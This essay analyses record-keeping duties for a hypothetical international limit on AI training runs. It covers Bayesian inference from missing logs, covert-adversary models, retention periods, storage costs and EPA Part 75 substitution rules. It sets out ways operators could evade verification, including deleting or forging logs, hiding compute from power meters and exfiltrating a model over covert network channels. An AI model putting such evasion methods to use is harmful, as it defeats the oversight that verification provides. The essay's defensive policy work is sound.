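# Record-keeping duties in AI agreements and what missing compute and training records should prove

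## Why a missing record can count as evidence

A record-keeping duty requires a company or a state to keep certain records for a set time (the retention period) so that someone else can check them later. Banks, for example, must keep transaction records. An international agreement limiting the training of artificial intelligence (AI) models could impose a similar duty on data centers and settle in advance what follows when a record is missing. No such duty is in force internationally. Proposals for one come from research on verification, which is how parties to an agreement find out whether the others are complying. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can verify compliance.

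### A limit on training, and who holds the evidence

A training run is the computation that turns data into an AI model. The model consists of millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which a program adjusts slightly after each batch of data. Training takes place on a cluster, a large group of specialized chips with fast connections that let them share one job. The largest models require thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Software called a scheduler assigns jobs to chips and normally logs which job ran where and when.

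The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, lists 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and assumes that one Nvidia H100 chip performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that rated speed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 116 days on a thousand H100s but only 28 hours on 100,000, so a day or two of missing logs from the larger cluster could cover most or all of the run. Clusters are getting that big. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts frontier development near the scale of hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2025.

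*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how such a limit might work in a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each side would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and neither would carry out such a run undeclared or unmonitored. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and cluster owners to generate tamper-evident records. An append-only log, for example, lets its owner add entries but not remove or change any without being noticed. A jointly governed secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and other monitoring. The company or state that runs the chips and must keep the records is the operator (technical papers say "prover"). The state or international body that does the checking is the verifier.

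The operator holds nearly all the evidence. Outsiders can see a data center and estimate its power use, but as Shavit points out, training a beneficial model and training one for criminal misuse take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Code and data are also what operators most want to keep secret. The technical proposals therefore leave the records with the operator and give the verifier something less revealing. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft of June 2026, describes a design in which the verifier receives only commitments. These are cryptographic hashes, short strings computed from each record, which fix its content without disclosing it. At any later time, the verifier can pick commitments at random and demand that the operator feed the matching records into a secure checking environment.

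Shavit divides the evidence in much the same way. Chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in their memory. The operator keeps a training transcript, which contains the data order, settings, random seed and saved checkpoints needed to re-run parts of the training. An inspector who finds a fingerprint on a chip knows that something ran there, but can't learn what it was if the operator has lost the transcript.

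A gap is a period or item for which a required record is missing, is unreadable or fails its integrity check, for instance because it no longer matches its hash.

### The arithmetic of a gap

In *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, Stephens (2011) uses probability theory to examine the common motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, and asks when lacking evidence for a claim is evidence against it. For a missing training log, the claim is that the operator complied.

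Evidence is probative if it makes a disputed fact more or less likely to be true. In United States courts, Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Test for Relevant Evidence* (2011), requires only that evidence have "any tendency" to do this and that the fact matter to the case. The strength of evidence can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the accusation is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the accusation is false. *The Legal Concept of Evidence*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with a blood match. If half of the possible suspects share the accused's blood type, a match has a ratio of 2 to 1. If only a quarter share it, an innocent person is less likely to match, and the ratio rises to 4 to 1.

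A record-keeping duty works on gaps in the same way. Suppose (the figures are invented) that before anyone looks at the records there is a 2 percent chance that a given operator has broken the training limit, and that 60 percent of violators leave a gap, because they delete or never write the logs that would expose them. Suppose also that 3 percent of compliant operators leave a gap, through failed disks, botched upgrades and the like. Bayes' rule gives the chance of a breach once the verifier has found a gap:

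P(breach | gap) = (0.60 × 0.02) / (0.60 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98) = 0.012 / 0.0414 ≈ 29 percent

Among 1,000 operators, 20 are violators, and 12 of those leave a gap in their records. About 29 of the 980 compliant operators also leave one, so violators account for 12 of about 41 gaps. A gap therefore raises the probability that an operator is a violator from 2 percent to about 29 percent, but most operators with a gap are innocent.

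If a retention duty with compulsory backups cuts accidental loss from 3 percent to 0.1 percent, about one compliant operator in the thousand leaves a gap, alongside the same 12 violators. The chance that any one gap hides a breach then rises to about 92 percent. A missing record becomes stronger evidence because compliant operators lose fewer records, even though the violators behave as before.

The probability that an operator with a gap is guilty depends partly on the prior chance of guilt. Concluding that the operator is 97 percent likely to be guilty because only 3 percent of compliant operators leave gaps ignores that prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) calls this error the prosecutor's fallacy and gives a similar example. A blood sample matches the defendant, 5 percent of unrelated people would match by coincidence, and the prior chance that the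 defendant is the source is 1 percent. The match raises that chance to about 17 percent, not 95.

The result also depends on the period counted. A loss rate of 0.1 percent a month means that about 1.2 percent of compliant operators will have a gap at some point in the year. The table shows how the result changes with this yearly rate, and what happens if breaches are ten times rarer, still assuming that 60 percent of violators leave a gap.

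| Compliant operators that leave a gap | Likelihood ratio | Chance of breach given a gap, prior 2% | Chance of breach given a gap, prior 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 20 | 29% | 4% |
| 1.2% | 50 | 51% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 600 | 92% | 55% |

Real figures will be hard to get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics of this approach object that nobody has the numbers for most kinds of evidence, and that the answer depends on which group one compares with. A newly built cluster presumably loses more logs in its first month than a mature one does, so a verifier who applies the mature cluster's rate to it will mistake startup problems for guilt. The arithmetic is therefore more useful for showing what an agreement should try to change (the rate of innocent loss) than for reaching verdicts.

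### The covert adversary

Violators choose whether to leave gaps based on the consequences they expect, so the 60 percent can change, although the example treats it as fixed.

The usual model for such an actor comes from cryptography. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) defines a covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. This model falls between two older ones, the "semi-honest" party, who follows the protocol but snoops, and the "malicious" party, who may break it in any way. Aumann and Lindell believe it describes many business, financial, political and diplomatic settings, where the parties cannot risk the embarrassment of exposure. Their definition allows some cheating to succeed, but it sets a minimum chance of detection using a deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. If a strategy would let the cheat succeed with probability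 p, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least ε × p.

Shavit applies the model to AI training, where the operator may gain from breaking the rule but will try only if it can still appear compliant. Cankaya extends it to rival states and concludes that the verifier need not block every attempt, since a covert cheat fails if it is detected even once. Much of the verification can therefore rely on random checks. This does not work against a government that is ready to leave the agreement and train openly.

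Missing records matter to a covert adversary because they make it unclear whether it has been caught cheating. In one version of Aumann and Lindell's definition, an idealized referee announces that someone cheated and names the culprit. Data centers have no such referee, and Cankaya notes that a failed hash check doesn't show whether the cause was an evasion attempt, a cosmic ray or a software misjudgment. Deleting records is an attractive way to cheat if the agreement has no rule for missing ones. A violator who forges a log has to make it match the hashes, the chip fingerprints and whatever else the verifier holds. Deleting the log requires only a plausible story about a storage failure, and most governments can tolerate looking careless.

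An agreed consequence takes some of that comfort away, but it can also make a gap weaker evidence of a breach. Suppose that violators respond by forging records instead of deleting them, so that only 6 percent of them leave a gap. Even with innocent loss at 0.1 percent, the chance of a breach behind a gap then falls from 92 percent to 55 percent, and the verifier needs another way to catch the forgeries. A full set of records does not prove compliance either. On the original figures, it lowers the chance of a breach from 2 percent to about 0.8 percent, because 40 percent of violators leave no gap.

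The opposite error is to treat every malfunction as cheating. Cankaya warns that false alarms will then quickly cause the agreement to collapse. One remedy is an error budget, an agreed amount of record loss that carries no consequence. Cankaya proposes something similar for the checking equipment, where faults would raise suspicion only above a rate fixed beforehand.

### Three questions in one

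People discussing missing records often treat three separate questions as one: whether the operator broke its duty to keep records, whether it broke the training limit, and who has to prove what.

A verifier can usually tell whether an operator broke the record duty by asking for the records the agreement lists and checking whether the operator has them. In Cankaya's design, an operator that cannot supply a record matching its commitment fails the challenge, whatever the reason.

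An operator's breach of a duty to keep records does not establish that it trained a forbidden model. Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving Things 260* (2025) reports an English appeal in which the claimant relied on a garage's failure to keep proper air monitoring records. The trial judge had refused to draw an adverse inference, meaning a conclusion that the contents of the missing records would have hurt the garage. The claimant argued that the judge should have drawn this inference and used it to dismiss expert evidence, but the Court of Appeal rejected the argument.

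Writers on AI verification are sometimes rather quick to infer a breach of the training limit from a breach of the record duty. Shavit compares the scheme to a financial audit and treats refusal to comply with the checks as an indication of guilt. That seems right for a deliberate refusal, but an operator who lost records in a fire has not refused to comply. Baker and colleagues, who are more careful, note that an agreement could presume a substantive violation from non-cooperation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and that it could define non-cooperation as a procedural violation. An agreement could adopt either rule or both.

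What the gap could have hidden also matters. According to a handout by Di Bello, American courts often ask first whether the missing evidence could have made a difference. They then ask how it went missing, whether anyone had a duty to preserve it, and what the remedy should be. For training records, answering the first question is partly a calculation. A ten-minute gap is too short to hide a run that needs 28 hours, though many short gaps might add up to enough time. The verifier can also use compute accounting, which means showing that the unexplained chip time is too little for a forbidden run.

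The party with the burden of proof must establish a disputed fact, and loses if the evidence is insufficient. Without a special rule, a verifier that alleges a breach would bear this burden, and an operator could benefit from its own missing logs. A column in the New Law Journal describes a similar problem in court. A worker claimed to have been exposed to excessive noise at work, but the employer had never measured it. The worker first lost for lack of records, then won on appeal because the employer was responsible for their absence.

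A presumption deals with such cases in advance by requiring the decision-maker to draw a particular conclusion from a stated fact. It is rebuttable if the other side may disprove that conclusion. Rebuttable presumptions differ in how much they require of the other side. Under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, the party facing the presumption has to produce evidence against it. The Idaho Supreme Court's version, *I.R.E. 301. Presumption in General in Civil Actions and Proceedings*, specifies that the burden of persuasion does not shift and that the party need only produce enough evidence for reasonable minds to conclude that the presumed fact is untrue. A treaty could copy this rule, or go further and require the operator to prove its innocence.

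How sure the decision-maker must be is also a choice. On the probabilistic reading described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a civil claim needs a probability above 50 percent, while writers on criminal trials assume a notional 90 or 95 percent. If a missing record made a violation 29 percent likely, it would fail the civil test. If it made a violation 92 percent likely, it would pass the civil test and meet a criminal threshold of 90 percent but not 95. No court has set a figure for disputes between states. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt that government would accept, and neither came from a seismologist.

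An agreement could give a gap any of four meanings:

- The verifier fills it with a worst-case figure under a substitution rule, which replaces missing data with a number computed by an agreed formula.
- The verifier presumes that the operator broke the training limit, unless the operator disproves it.
- The agreement punishes the missing record as a violation in its own right, and nobody infers anything about training from it.
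- The gap gives the verifier a reason to investigate, and any conclusion about training waits for what the investigation finds.

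## What must be kept, for how long and at what cost

A verifier can call a record missing only if the agreement required the operator to keep it. The agreement therefore needs to list the records and how long to keep each one. Most proposals draw on five kinds of records: training transcripts, scheduler job records, chip inventories, power readings and network traffic. No single kind is enough to show that an operator stayed under a training limit.

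### What each record can prove

Shavit proposed the compulsory training transcript, adapting it from a technique called proof of learning, in which whoever trains a model keeps a transcript to show later that the model is theirs. The transcript includes a series of checkpoints (copies of all the weights at one moment). A checker picks two neighboring checkpoints, re-runs the training between them and sees whether the result is close to the second one. The match is only approximate because the hardware adds a little noise. Shavit's version has to withstand more determined cheating, since an operator hiding a forbidden run may be willing to use more computation to fake a transcript than the run itself took.

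A genuine transcript shows how much computation went into a model and what data it was trained on, but it can't rule out that the operator also trained other models. The operator has to keep transcripts for small runs too, because a verifier can't tell from a fingerprint of weights found on a chip whether they came from a small run or a large one. Shavit also wants every run to begin from random weights that the verifier can reproduce. Otherwise an operator could pass off one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last stopped.

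Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose two registries in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. One holds the transcripts, and the other briefly lists every job in the data center, giving its size, project and model and whether it was training or inference (running a finished model). A scheduler's job records could supply much of that list. The list is easy to fake, since a state that controls the data center can enter one big job as many small ones. Even accurate job records can mislead. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP may have used 1.5 × 10²⁵, and an operator could pass off hidden work as this kind of repetition.

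Job records account for chip time only if the verifier knows how many chips there are. Shavit proposes a directory that links each chip to its owner from the factory onward, with a new entry whenever a chip changes hands or breaks. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work recommends tracking chips rather than data centers, because many data centers train no AI and the chip supply chain is easier to secure. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that the agreement must also specify which types of chip it covers. The paper deals only with specialized AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics chips could also produce a violation. Gaps in the inventory are more worrying than most because the missing chips may be running somewhere else. Shavit proposes that the verifier investigate if one owner reports a large number of chips lost or destroyed beyond recognition.

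A verifier can take power readings with its own meter, but according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, power meters can't attest to anything about the computation inside the chip. Even the amount of computation is hard to infer, because the energy used per operation depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much work an operator could hide from a perfect meter. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a number format that fits more operations into the same time. A schedule designed to match the energy use of honest work hid at least 41 percent.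 With the tightest restrictions on the operator and a verifier able to re-run the declared work, the worst-case bound fell to 5.9 percent.

Other checks compare the electricity a chip draws with a reference recording of declared work, and that recording can also have gaps. In tests for *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a check whose reference covered only the stage in which a language model writes out its answer raised an alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chips were idle. So many alarms make the check useless, but the verifier will notice them. Other faults in the reference go unnoticed because the check misses hidden training and raises no alarm on declared work.

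Network records cover the data that enters and leaves the data center. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taps on every data cable into or out of the data center. The verifier again receives only hashes, while the operator stores the traffic itself for as long as the agreement requires. If the taps capture encrypted traffic, the operator must also store the keys, because losing a key leaves a gap in the records just as losing a disk does. The taps make it harder to get a forbidden model out of the data center, but do not directly prevent anyone from training it there. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could still, at worst, hide about 40 megabits per second in small variations in the answers from a 200,000-chip cluster, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

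The records are much stronger together because they allow compute accounting. The inventory establishes the total chip time, and the job records divide that time among declared uses. The verifier re-runs samples from the transcripts and stored traffic to confirm that those uses took place. Power readings then limit what else could have run.

The larger the cluster, the more complete this account must be. On 10,000 H100s at their rated speed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 3 percent of a year's chip time, so the operator has to account for at least 97 percent of that time. On 100,000 chips, it has to account for 99.7 percent. The best bound from power readings, 5.9 percent, would leave room for such a run in either cluster, though this comparison is rough because the measurements come from an older chip. Power readings can narrow the search, but they can't replace the operator's job records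 and transcripts.

### How long to keep them

A record has to survive until someone has had a fair chance to check it. If the retention period starts when the operator creates the record, it should be at least as long as

length of the training run + interval between inspections + time for checks and disputes.

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 116 days on a thousand H100s. If inspections happen every 30 days, as in Shavit's worked example, and checks and disputes take another 90 days (an invented figure), records must be kept for 236 days, or nearly eight months. But an operator can also do the same run in a year on about 317 chips, and records must then be kept for 16 months.

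An operator that knows the retention period can choose a slower training run that outlasts it. Under a six-month rule, the operator of a year-long run could have deleted the first half of the records by the time the run finished, including the proof that it started from random weights. The operator could then present the second half as the whole run. A simpler rule would start the retention period when the run ends and require the operator to keep all the run's records until that period is over, however long the run takes.

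The logs on the chips must last at least from one inspection to the next. In Shavit's example, each chip saves a fingerprint at random moments, on average once every ten days. After 30 days of use, the chance that a chip holds at least one is 1 − e⁻³, or 95 percent. If chips kept only the last seven days of fingerprints, that chance would fall to about 50 percent, and inspectors would need to examine nearly twice as many chips for the same confidence.

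These are minimum periods. The main reason to keep records longer is that the methods for checking them are immature and should improve. Researchers have already found ways to fool the original proof-of-learning test, and a later test may expose fakes that pass today. Shavit thinks this favors the verifier, because the operator has to commit to a transcript without knowing which tests it will face. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, likewise keeps some of its detection methods secret. If records are kept for a long time, they can also be checked with tests that nobody has invented yet, which should worry an operator trying to cheat undetected. Anti-doping authorities store athletes' samples for up to ten years for much the same reason.

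Scher and Thiergart estimate that data centers could set up a registry of transcripts in under a year, but that partial re-running would take one to five years to develop and a data center trusted by both sides would take one to six. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists transcript checking as requiring research and development. If an agreement came into force soon, it might be the sixth year before anyone could properly check the transcripts from the first. A two-year retention period would let operators destroy them before then.

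Transcripts get harder to use as they age. To replay a computation exactly, the verifier needs the software versions, the random seeds and a record of how the operator split the work across the chips, plus either identical hardware or an emulator. A specialist whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said that emulation is practical only at very small scales because it costs around 10,000 times as much. An agreement that requires ten years of transcripts should therefore also require someone to keep a set of the old chips working.

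### Periods in existing law

The EU's AI Act of 2024, states' safeguards agreements with the IAEA, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require organizations to keep records, for periods ranging from six months to more than ten years.

| Rule | What must be kept | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Automatic logs from high-risk AI systems | At least 6 months |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation of high-risk AI systems | 10 years after the system reaches the market |
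| IAEA safeguards agreements | Accounting and operating records for nuclear material | At least 5 years |
| California SB 53 | Unredacted versions of published safety documents | 5 years |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Safety protocol and test results | As long as the model is deployed, plus 5 years |

None of the AI laws in the table requires a record of what each chip did. The EU's six-month logs come from systems in use, such as software that screens job applicants, and are meant to let people trace what went wrong. The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to document how much computation they used in training, but not to keep the job records behind that figure. The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for most uses and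 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The proposal would not change the six-month and ten-year retention periods.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish safety documents. Developers may black out trade secrets and security details if they keep the full text for five years. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed also required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law. At the federal level, Executive Order 14110 for a time required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Kimpson and colleagues recall. A verifier can't check the reported total without the underlying records.

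Nuclear safeguards offer a closer model. The IAEA's standard agreement for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, published in 1972, requires records of every change in a plant's inventory, the measurements behind it, the operating data, and what the plant did to find the cause and size of any accidental loss. An AI agreement could likewise require the operator to file an explanation of each gap in its records while the evidence is fresh. Inspectors normally verify a plant's inventory about once a year, so five years of records cover several of these checks.

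Different types of AI records should be kept for different periods. Chip inventories are small and should be kept for the life of the chips. Transcripts should be kept for years, for the reasons above, while customers' prompts are so sensitive that they may have to be deleted within days. Financial regulators already vary the period by type of record. For example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep some records for six years and others for three.

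### What storage costs

Storage costs little compared with AI chips, but the published estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. Baker and colleagues calculate that storing usage data (customers' prompts and the like) adds on the order of 0.01 percent to the cost of processing it with a large model. They assume a two-terabyte drive that costs $90 and lasts a year, a 70-billion-parameter model running on an H100 at $2 an hour, and an operator that keeps each byte for one month. Keeping each byte for five years would raise the figure to about 1 percent. That is probably too high, because drives usually last longer than a year, but storing data for several years would still cost well over the published estimate.

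Cankaya and colleagues arrive at a similar size from a deliberately wasteful case. They suppose that each of 100,000 chips produces 2,000 tokens (word fragments) per second and that every token leaves the data center in its own 200-byte wrapper. A year of this traffic would fill 1,260 petabytes, though better formats and compression could reduce that by several orders of magnitude. Drives to hold one copy of the full volume would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center, and a compulsory backup would double the drive cost.

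Checkpoints can be more expensive. Shavit notes that each may require terabytes. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, and typically about 14 with the optimizer state, the extra numbers needed to resume training. If the operator trains this model for 116 days on a thousand H100s and saves a checkpoint every hour, it will have nearly 2,800 checkpoints totaling 39 petabytes. Storing them costs about €700,000 at Cankaya and colleagues' price for drives, while renting the chips at $2 an hour each costs about $5.6 million. Saving one checkpoint a day instead reduces the storage cost to about €29,000.

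Daily checkpoints shift the burden to the verifier. To check one segment, it must re-run a day's work by a thousand chips, which would take a trusted cluster of 100 similar chips ten days. A one-hour segment would take ten hours. One compromise would be to keep hourly checkpoints until the run has passed inspection and only daily ones after that. Shavit expects operators to accept a 1 percent overhead much more readily than a 20 percent one, and the interval between checkpoints could determine which they face.

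Random checks save the verifier work, but they don't let the operator store less. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges will detect false records with 96 percent confidence even if only one record in a thousand is false. Since the operator can't predict which records the verifier will pick, it has to keep them all. *OVIG* (2026) describes a scheme that selects training intervals for checking only after the run is over. It assumes that the provider still has the data needed to replay them, which a record-keeping duty has to ensure.

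### The confidentiality objection

The more serious objection to long retention is that some of the data should not be stored at all. Training data and customers' prompts can include medical records or classified intelligence. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that storing such material creates a risk of leaks and may conflict with data protection law. Some AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, offer customers a "zero data retention" option, which they could not honor if they had to keep every prompt.

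Checking compliance with a training limit can require keeping customers' prompts. An operator accused of secret training will often answer that its chips were busy serving customers. A verifier can test this by re-running some of the stored prompts and checking them against the stored answers, but these are the most private records in the data center.

Techniques that hide the data from the verifier only partly answer the objection. *Training Witnesses* (2026), for instance, describes a proof about training data that any verifier can check with little computation and very little loss of privacy, but the hospital or ministry that supplied the data may be just as worried about it being stored on the operator's disks. Baker and colleagues offer five replies that address storage itself, and an agreement could combine them.

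- The operator could keep usage data only briefly, perhaps for days, especially if checks find no discrepancy.
- It could encrypt the data and hold it in a physically secure site or in the country of the data's owner.
- Large customers could keep their own logs and hand them over on request.
- Customers with little data could be exempt from storage and simply confirm to the verifier that their use was compliant.
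- The operator could store only a random sample.

A short retention period is the easiest of these to adopt, and it seems right for usage data. But the verifier must then pick its samples within days and can't re-examine the rest later with better tools. Encryption and local storage keep that possible, but they add more sites and keys that could be lost.

An operator might be able to exploit the exemption for small customers without their collusion. A large deception would require an implausible number of these customers to collude, but Baker and colleagues concede that customers might not notice if a somewhat smaller model than the declared one handled their requests. The smaller model would need less chip time, and the operator could use the time saved for training.

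If customers keep their own logs, the agreement would have to settle who is responsible when a customer loses them. Holding the operator responsible seems the better rule. Its compliance would then depend on the backups of a company it doesn't control, but it can write storage terms into its contracts or decline to serve customers who refuse them. If nobody were responsible, a friendly customer could deliberately lose records on the operator's behalf.

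Sampling would reduce both the cost and the exposure, but an operator that chooses the sample can adjust its data slightly until the records it wants to show are selected. Baker and colleagues prefer to have the verifier choose blindly from a list of hashes, after which the operator keeps the chosen records and deletes the others. Even then, an operator that learns the choice while the work is still running might change its behavior in response.

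Privacy law need not be an obstacle if governments write the record-keeping duty into national law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets a company refuse an erasure request when EU or national law requires it to keep the data. A treaty that bound only states, without domestic legislation, would leave companies facing conflicting demands from the treaty and privacy law. Security concerns are harder to resolve through legislation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even the location of chips or a country's total computing capacity can reveal strategic information. Governments may therefore object to the inventory as strongly as hospitals object to stored prompts.

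For some chips, the agreement could avoid the problem by limiting what they can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing them into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. Such a group can still answer customers' text prompts but can't contribute efficiently to a large training run, so the operator doesn't need stored prompts to prove that the chips weren't used for one. Inspectors would check the cables and network equipment instead. The limits might rule out permitted work with images or video, and better methods for training over slow connections could make them useless.

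## First view: fill the gap with a worst-case figure

Even an operator with good backups will lose some records. A substitution rule fills each gap with a figure from an agreed formula that errs on the high side. American power plants have reported their emissions under such a rule since the 1990s, so there is long experience with it, though for pollution rather than computing.

### The case for substitution

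The main advantage of substituting a worst-case figure is that nobody has to find out why a record is missing. To prove that an operator deleted a log on purpose, a verifier would have to reconstruct what happened inside the data center, probably with the operator's own staff as witnesses. A substitution rule gives the same figure whether a disk failed or someone deleted the log deliberately. This also helps diplomacy between rival states, because the verifier can apply the rule without accusing anyone of lying.

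The rule also removes much of the reason to delete records. If the formula always gives a figure at least as high as the true one, an operator that destroys a damaging log is no better off than if it had handed the log over, and an operator with nothing to hide does better by keeping its records. A covert adversary that blames a storage failure gains nothing, even if everyone believes it.

Officials who ran the American program also value the speed of this approach. The Acid Rain Program limits sulfur dioxide (SO₂) from power plants through tradeable allowances, each good for one ton, and every plant must hold enough of them at the end of the year to cover its emissions. Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte (2006), in *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program*, explain that frequent court cases would have delayed this year-end check and unsettled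 the market. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), where all three worked, therefore relied on automatic rules wherever it could. The three officials count only nine enforcement cases about monitoring in ten years.

The penalty for emitting more than one's allowances cover is also automatic. For 2004, the owners of four of the program's 3,391 generating units owed about $1.4 million for 465 excess tons. Buying the allowances would have cost them $139,500. Owners can work out these costs in advance. They can also work out the charge for each hour of missing data, which rises as a plant's record-keeping gets worse.

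### How Part 75 fills a gap

The rule for missing data is in Part 75 of title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, usually written 40 CFR Part 75. Coal-fired plants in the program must continuously measure the SO₂ concentration in their chimney gas. An hour counts as missing if the monitor broke down, was under maintenance, or missed or failed a quality test. How harshly the rule treats that hour depends on the monitor's availability, which EPA (2021) defines as

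availability = (operating hours with valid data ÷ all operating hours) × 100.

The calculation covers the plant's last 8,760 operating hours, meaning hours in which it ran. That is one year for a plant that never stops and two years for a plant that runs half the time. eCFR's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures*, part of the government's online regulations, limits the calculation to the past three years. A plant with fewer than 8,760 operating hours in that time uses all of them. The plant recalculates the percentage every hour, including during an outage.

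Suppose an SO₂ monitor fails for 30 hours (all the readings are invented). It showed 400 parts per million (ppm) in the hour before the failure and 440 in the hour after, an average of 420. Over the last 720 hours of valid data, 90 percent of readings were at or below 520 ppm (the 90th percentile), the 95th percentile was 560, and the highest reading was 650. The maximum potential concentration, roughly the most the plant's fuel could produce, is 1,500 ppm. At this plant's gas flow, 100 ppm amounts to 0.4 tons of SO₂ an hour. The table uses the formulas in eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*.

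| Availability | Short gap | Longer gap | Figure for the 30-hour outage | SO₂ reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hour before and the hour after | Greater of that average and the 90th percentile of the last 720 hours | 520 ppm | 62 tons |
| 90% to below 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hour before and the hour after | Greater of that average and the 95th percentile of the last 720 hours | 560 ppm | 67 tons |
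| 80% to below 90% | Highest reading of the last 720 hours | Same | 650 ppm | 78 tons |
| Below 80% | Maximum potential concentration | Same | 1,500 ppm | 180 tons |

If the plant really emitted 420 ppm throughout, it released about 50 tons. With a good record, it reports 12 tons too many, which would have cost $3,600 at the 2004 allowance price of $300. With availability below 80 percent, it reports 130 tons too many, which would have cost about $39,000.

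The length of the gap also matters. For a monitor with at least 95 percent availability, a 24-hour outage adds 40 tons and a 25-hour outage adds 52, because the higher figure then applies to every hour of the gap. The plant therefore has a good reason to get the monitor working within a day.

A long outage also lowers availability while it lasts. A plant that runs constantly and starts with a perfect record falls below 95 percent after about 18 days without data, below 90 percent after 37 days and below 80 percent after 73. Later hours of the same outage therefore get higher figures than earlier ones. Because the calculation looks back a year or more, lost hours keep raising the figures used to fill new gaps long after the plant has repaired the monitor.

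eCFR's *Initial missing data procedures* are more lenient for new monitors. During the first 720 hours of valid data, a plant may fill a gap of any length with the average of the readings before and after it, although a plant with no earlier data must report the maximum. A plant can also avoid substitution by switching to a certified backup monitor. Both the initial leniency and the backup option would suit an AI agreement.

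### Plants that can show their controls were working

Many plants remove SO₂ from their chimney gas with a scrubber. If the scrubber failed, or its owner turned it off, while the monitor was down, the before-and-after average would be far too low because the hours on either side would look normal.

Section 75.34 of eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures* deals with this by requiring another set of records. For each missing hour, a plant with a scrubber needs operating readings, such as the flow of limestone slurry, that show the scrubber was working properly. Without them, it must report the maximum potential concentration for that hour, however high its availability. If it has a certified monitor upstream of the scrubber, it may use a reading from that monitor instead. In the example, a plant with 99 percent availability and no scrubber readings would report 180 tons instead of 62.

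A plant that does have the readings uses the ordinary formulas, with some relief when its availability is poor. If availability is between 80 and 90 percent, the plant may report the highest concentration recorded while the scrubber was working. Below 80 percent, it may report 1.25 times that concentration or the maximum expected with the scrubber on, whichever is greater. If the highest reading with a working scrubber was 600 ppm and the maximum expected is 700, the plant would report 750 ppm, or 90 tons, half of what it would otherwise owe. A plant official must certify in each quarterly report that the scrubber was working properly during the gaps.

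The federal rules for reporting greenhouse gases, 40 CFR Part 98, are much milder. According to eCFR's *Procedures for estimating missing data*, a plant missing a measurement of its fuel's carbon content uses the average of the values before and after the gap. For missing carbon dioxide concentrations, gas flow or fuel use, it makes the "best available estimate" from data such as its electricity output, and records how it did so. The figure does not rise with the length of the gap or the number of earlier gaps. Units in the Acid Rain Program must still use the Part 75 formulas for most of these values.

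The difference makes sense because Part 98 only collects reports, so a plant doesn't pay for each ton it reports and has less to gain from a low estimate. An AI operator suspected of secret training would have much to gain from one, so letting it fill a gap with its own best estimate seems unwise.

### How well plants keep their records

Plants lose very little data under Part 75. According to EPA, the median availability of SO₂ monitors at the end of 2020 was 99.8 percent, or about 18 missing hours for a plant that runs all year. Separately, EPA (2021) examined 181 million hours of readings from 2015 to 2019 and found that plants had used substitute figures for 0.6 percent of all readings and 0.9 percent of SO₂ readings. About 42 percent of the substituted hours used formulas that the agency classes as highly likely to overestimate emissions, so the harsher formulas are in regular use. EPA's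 *Progress Report* (2024), with data through 2023, still puts calculated values at under 1 percent.

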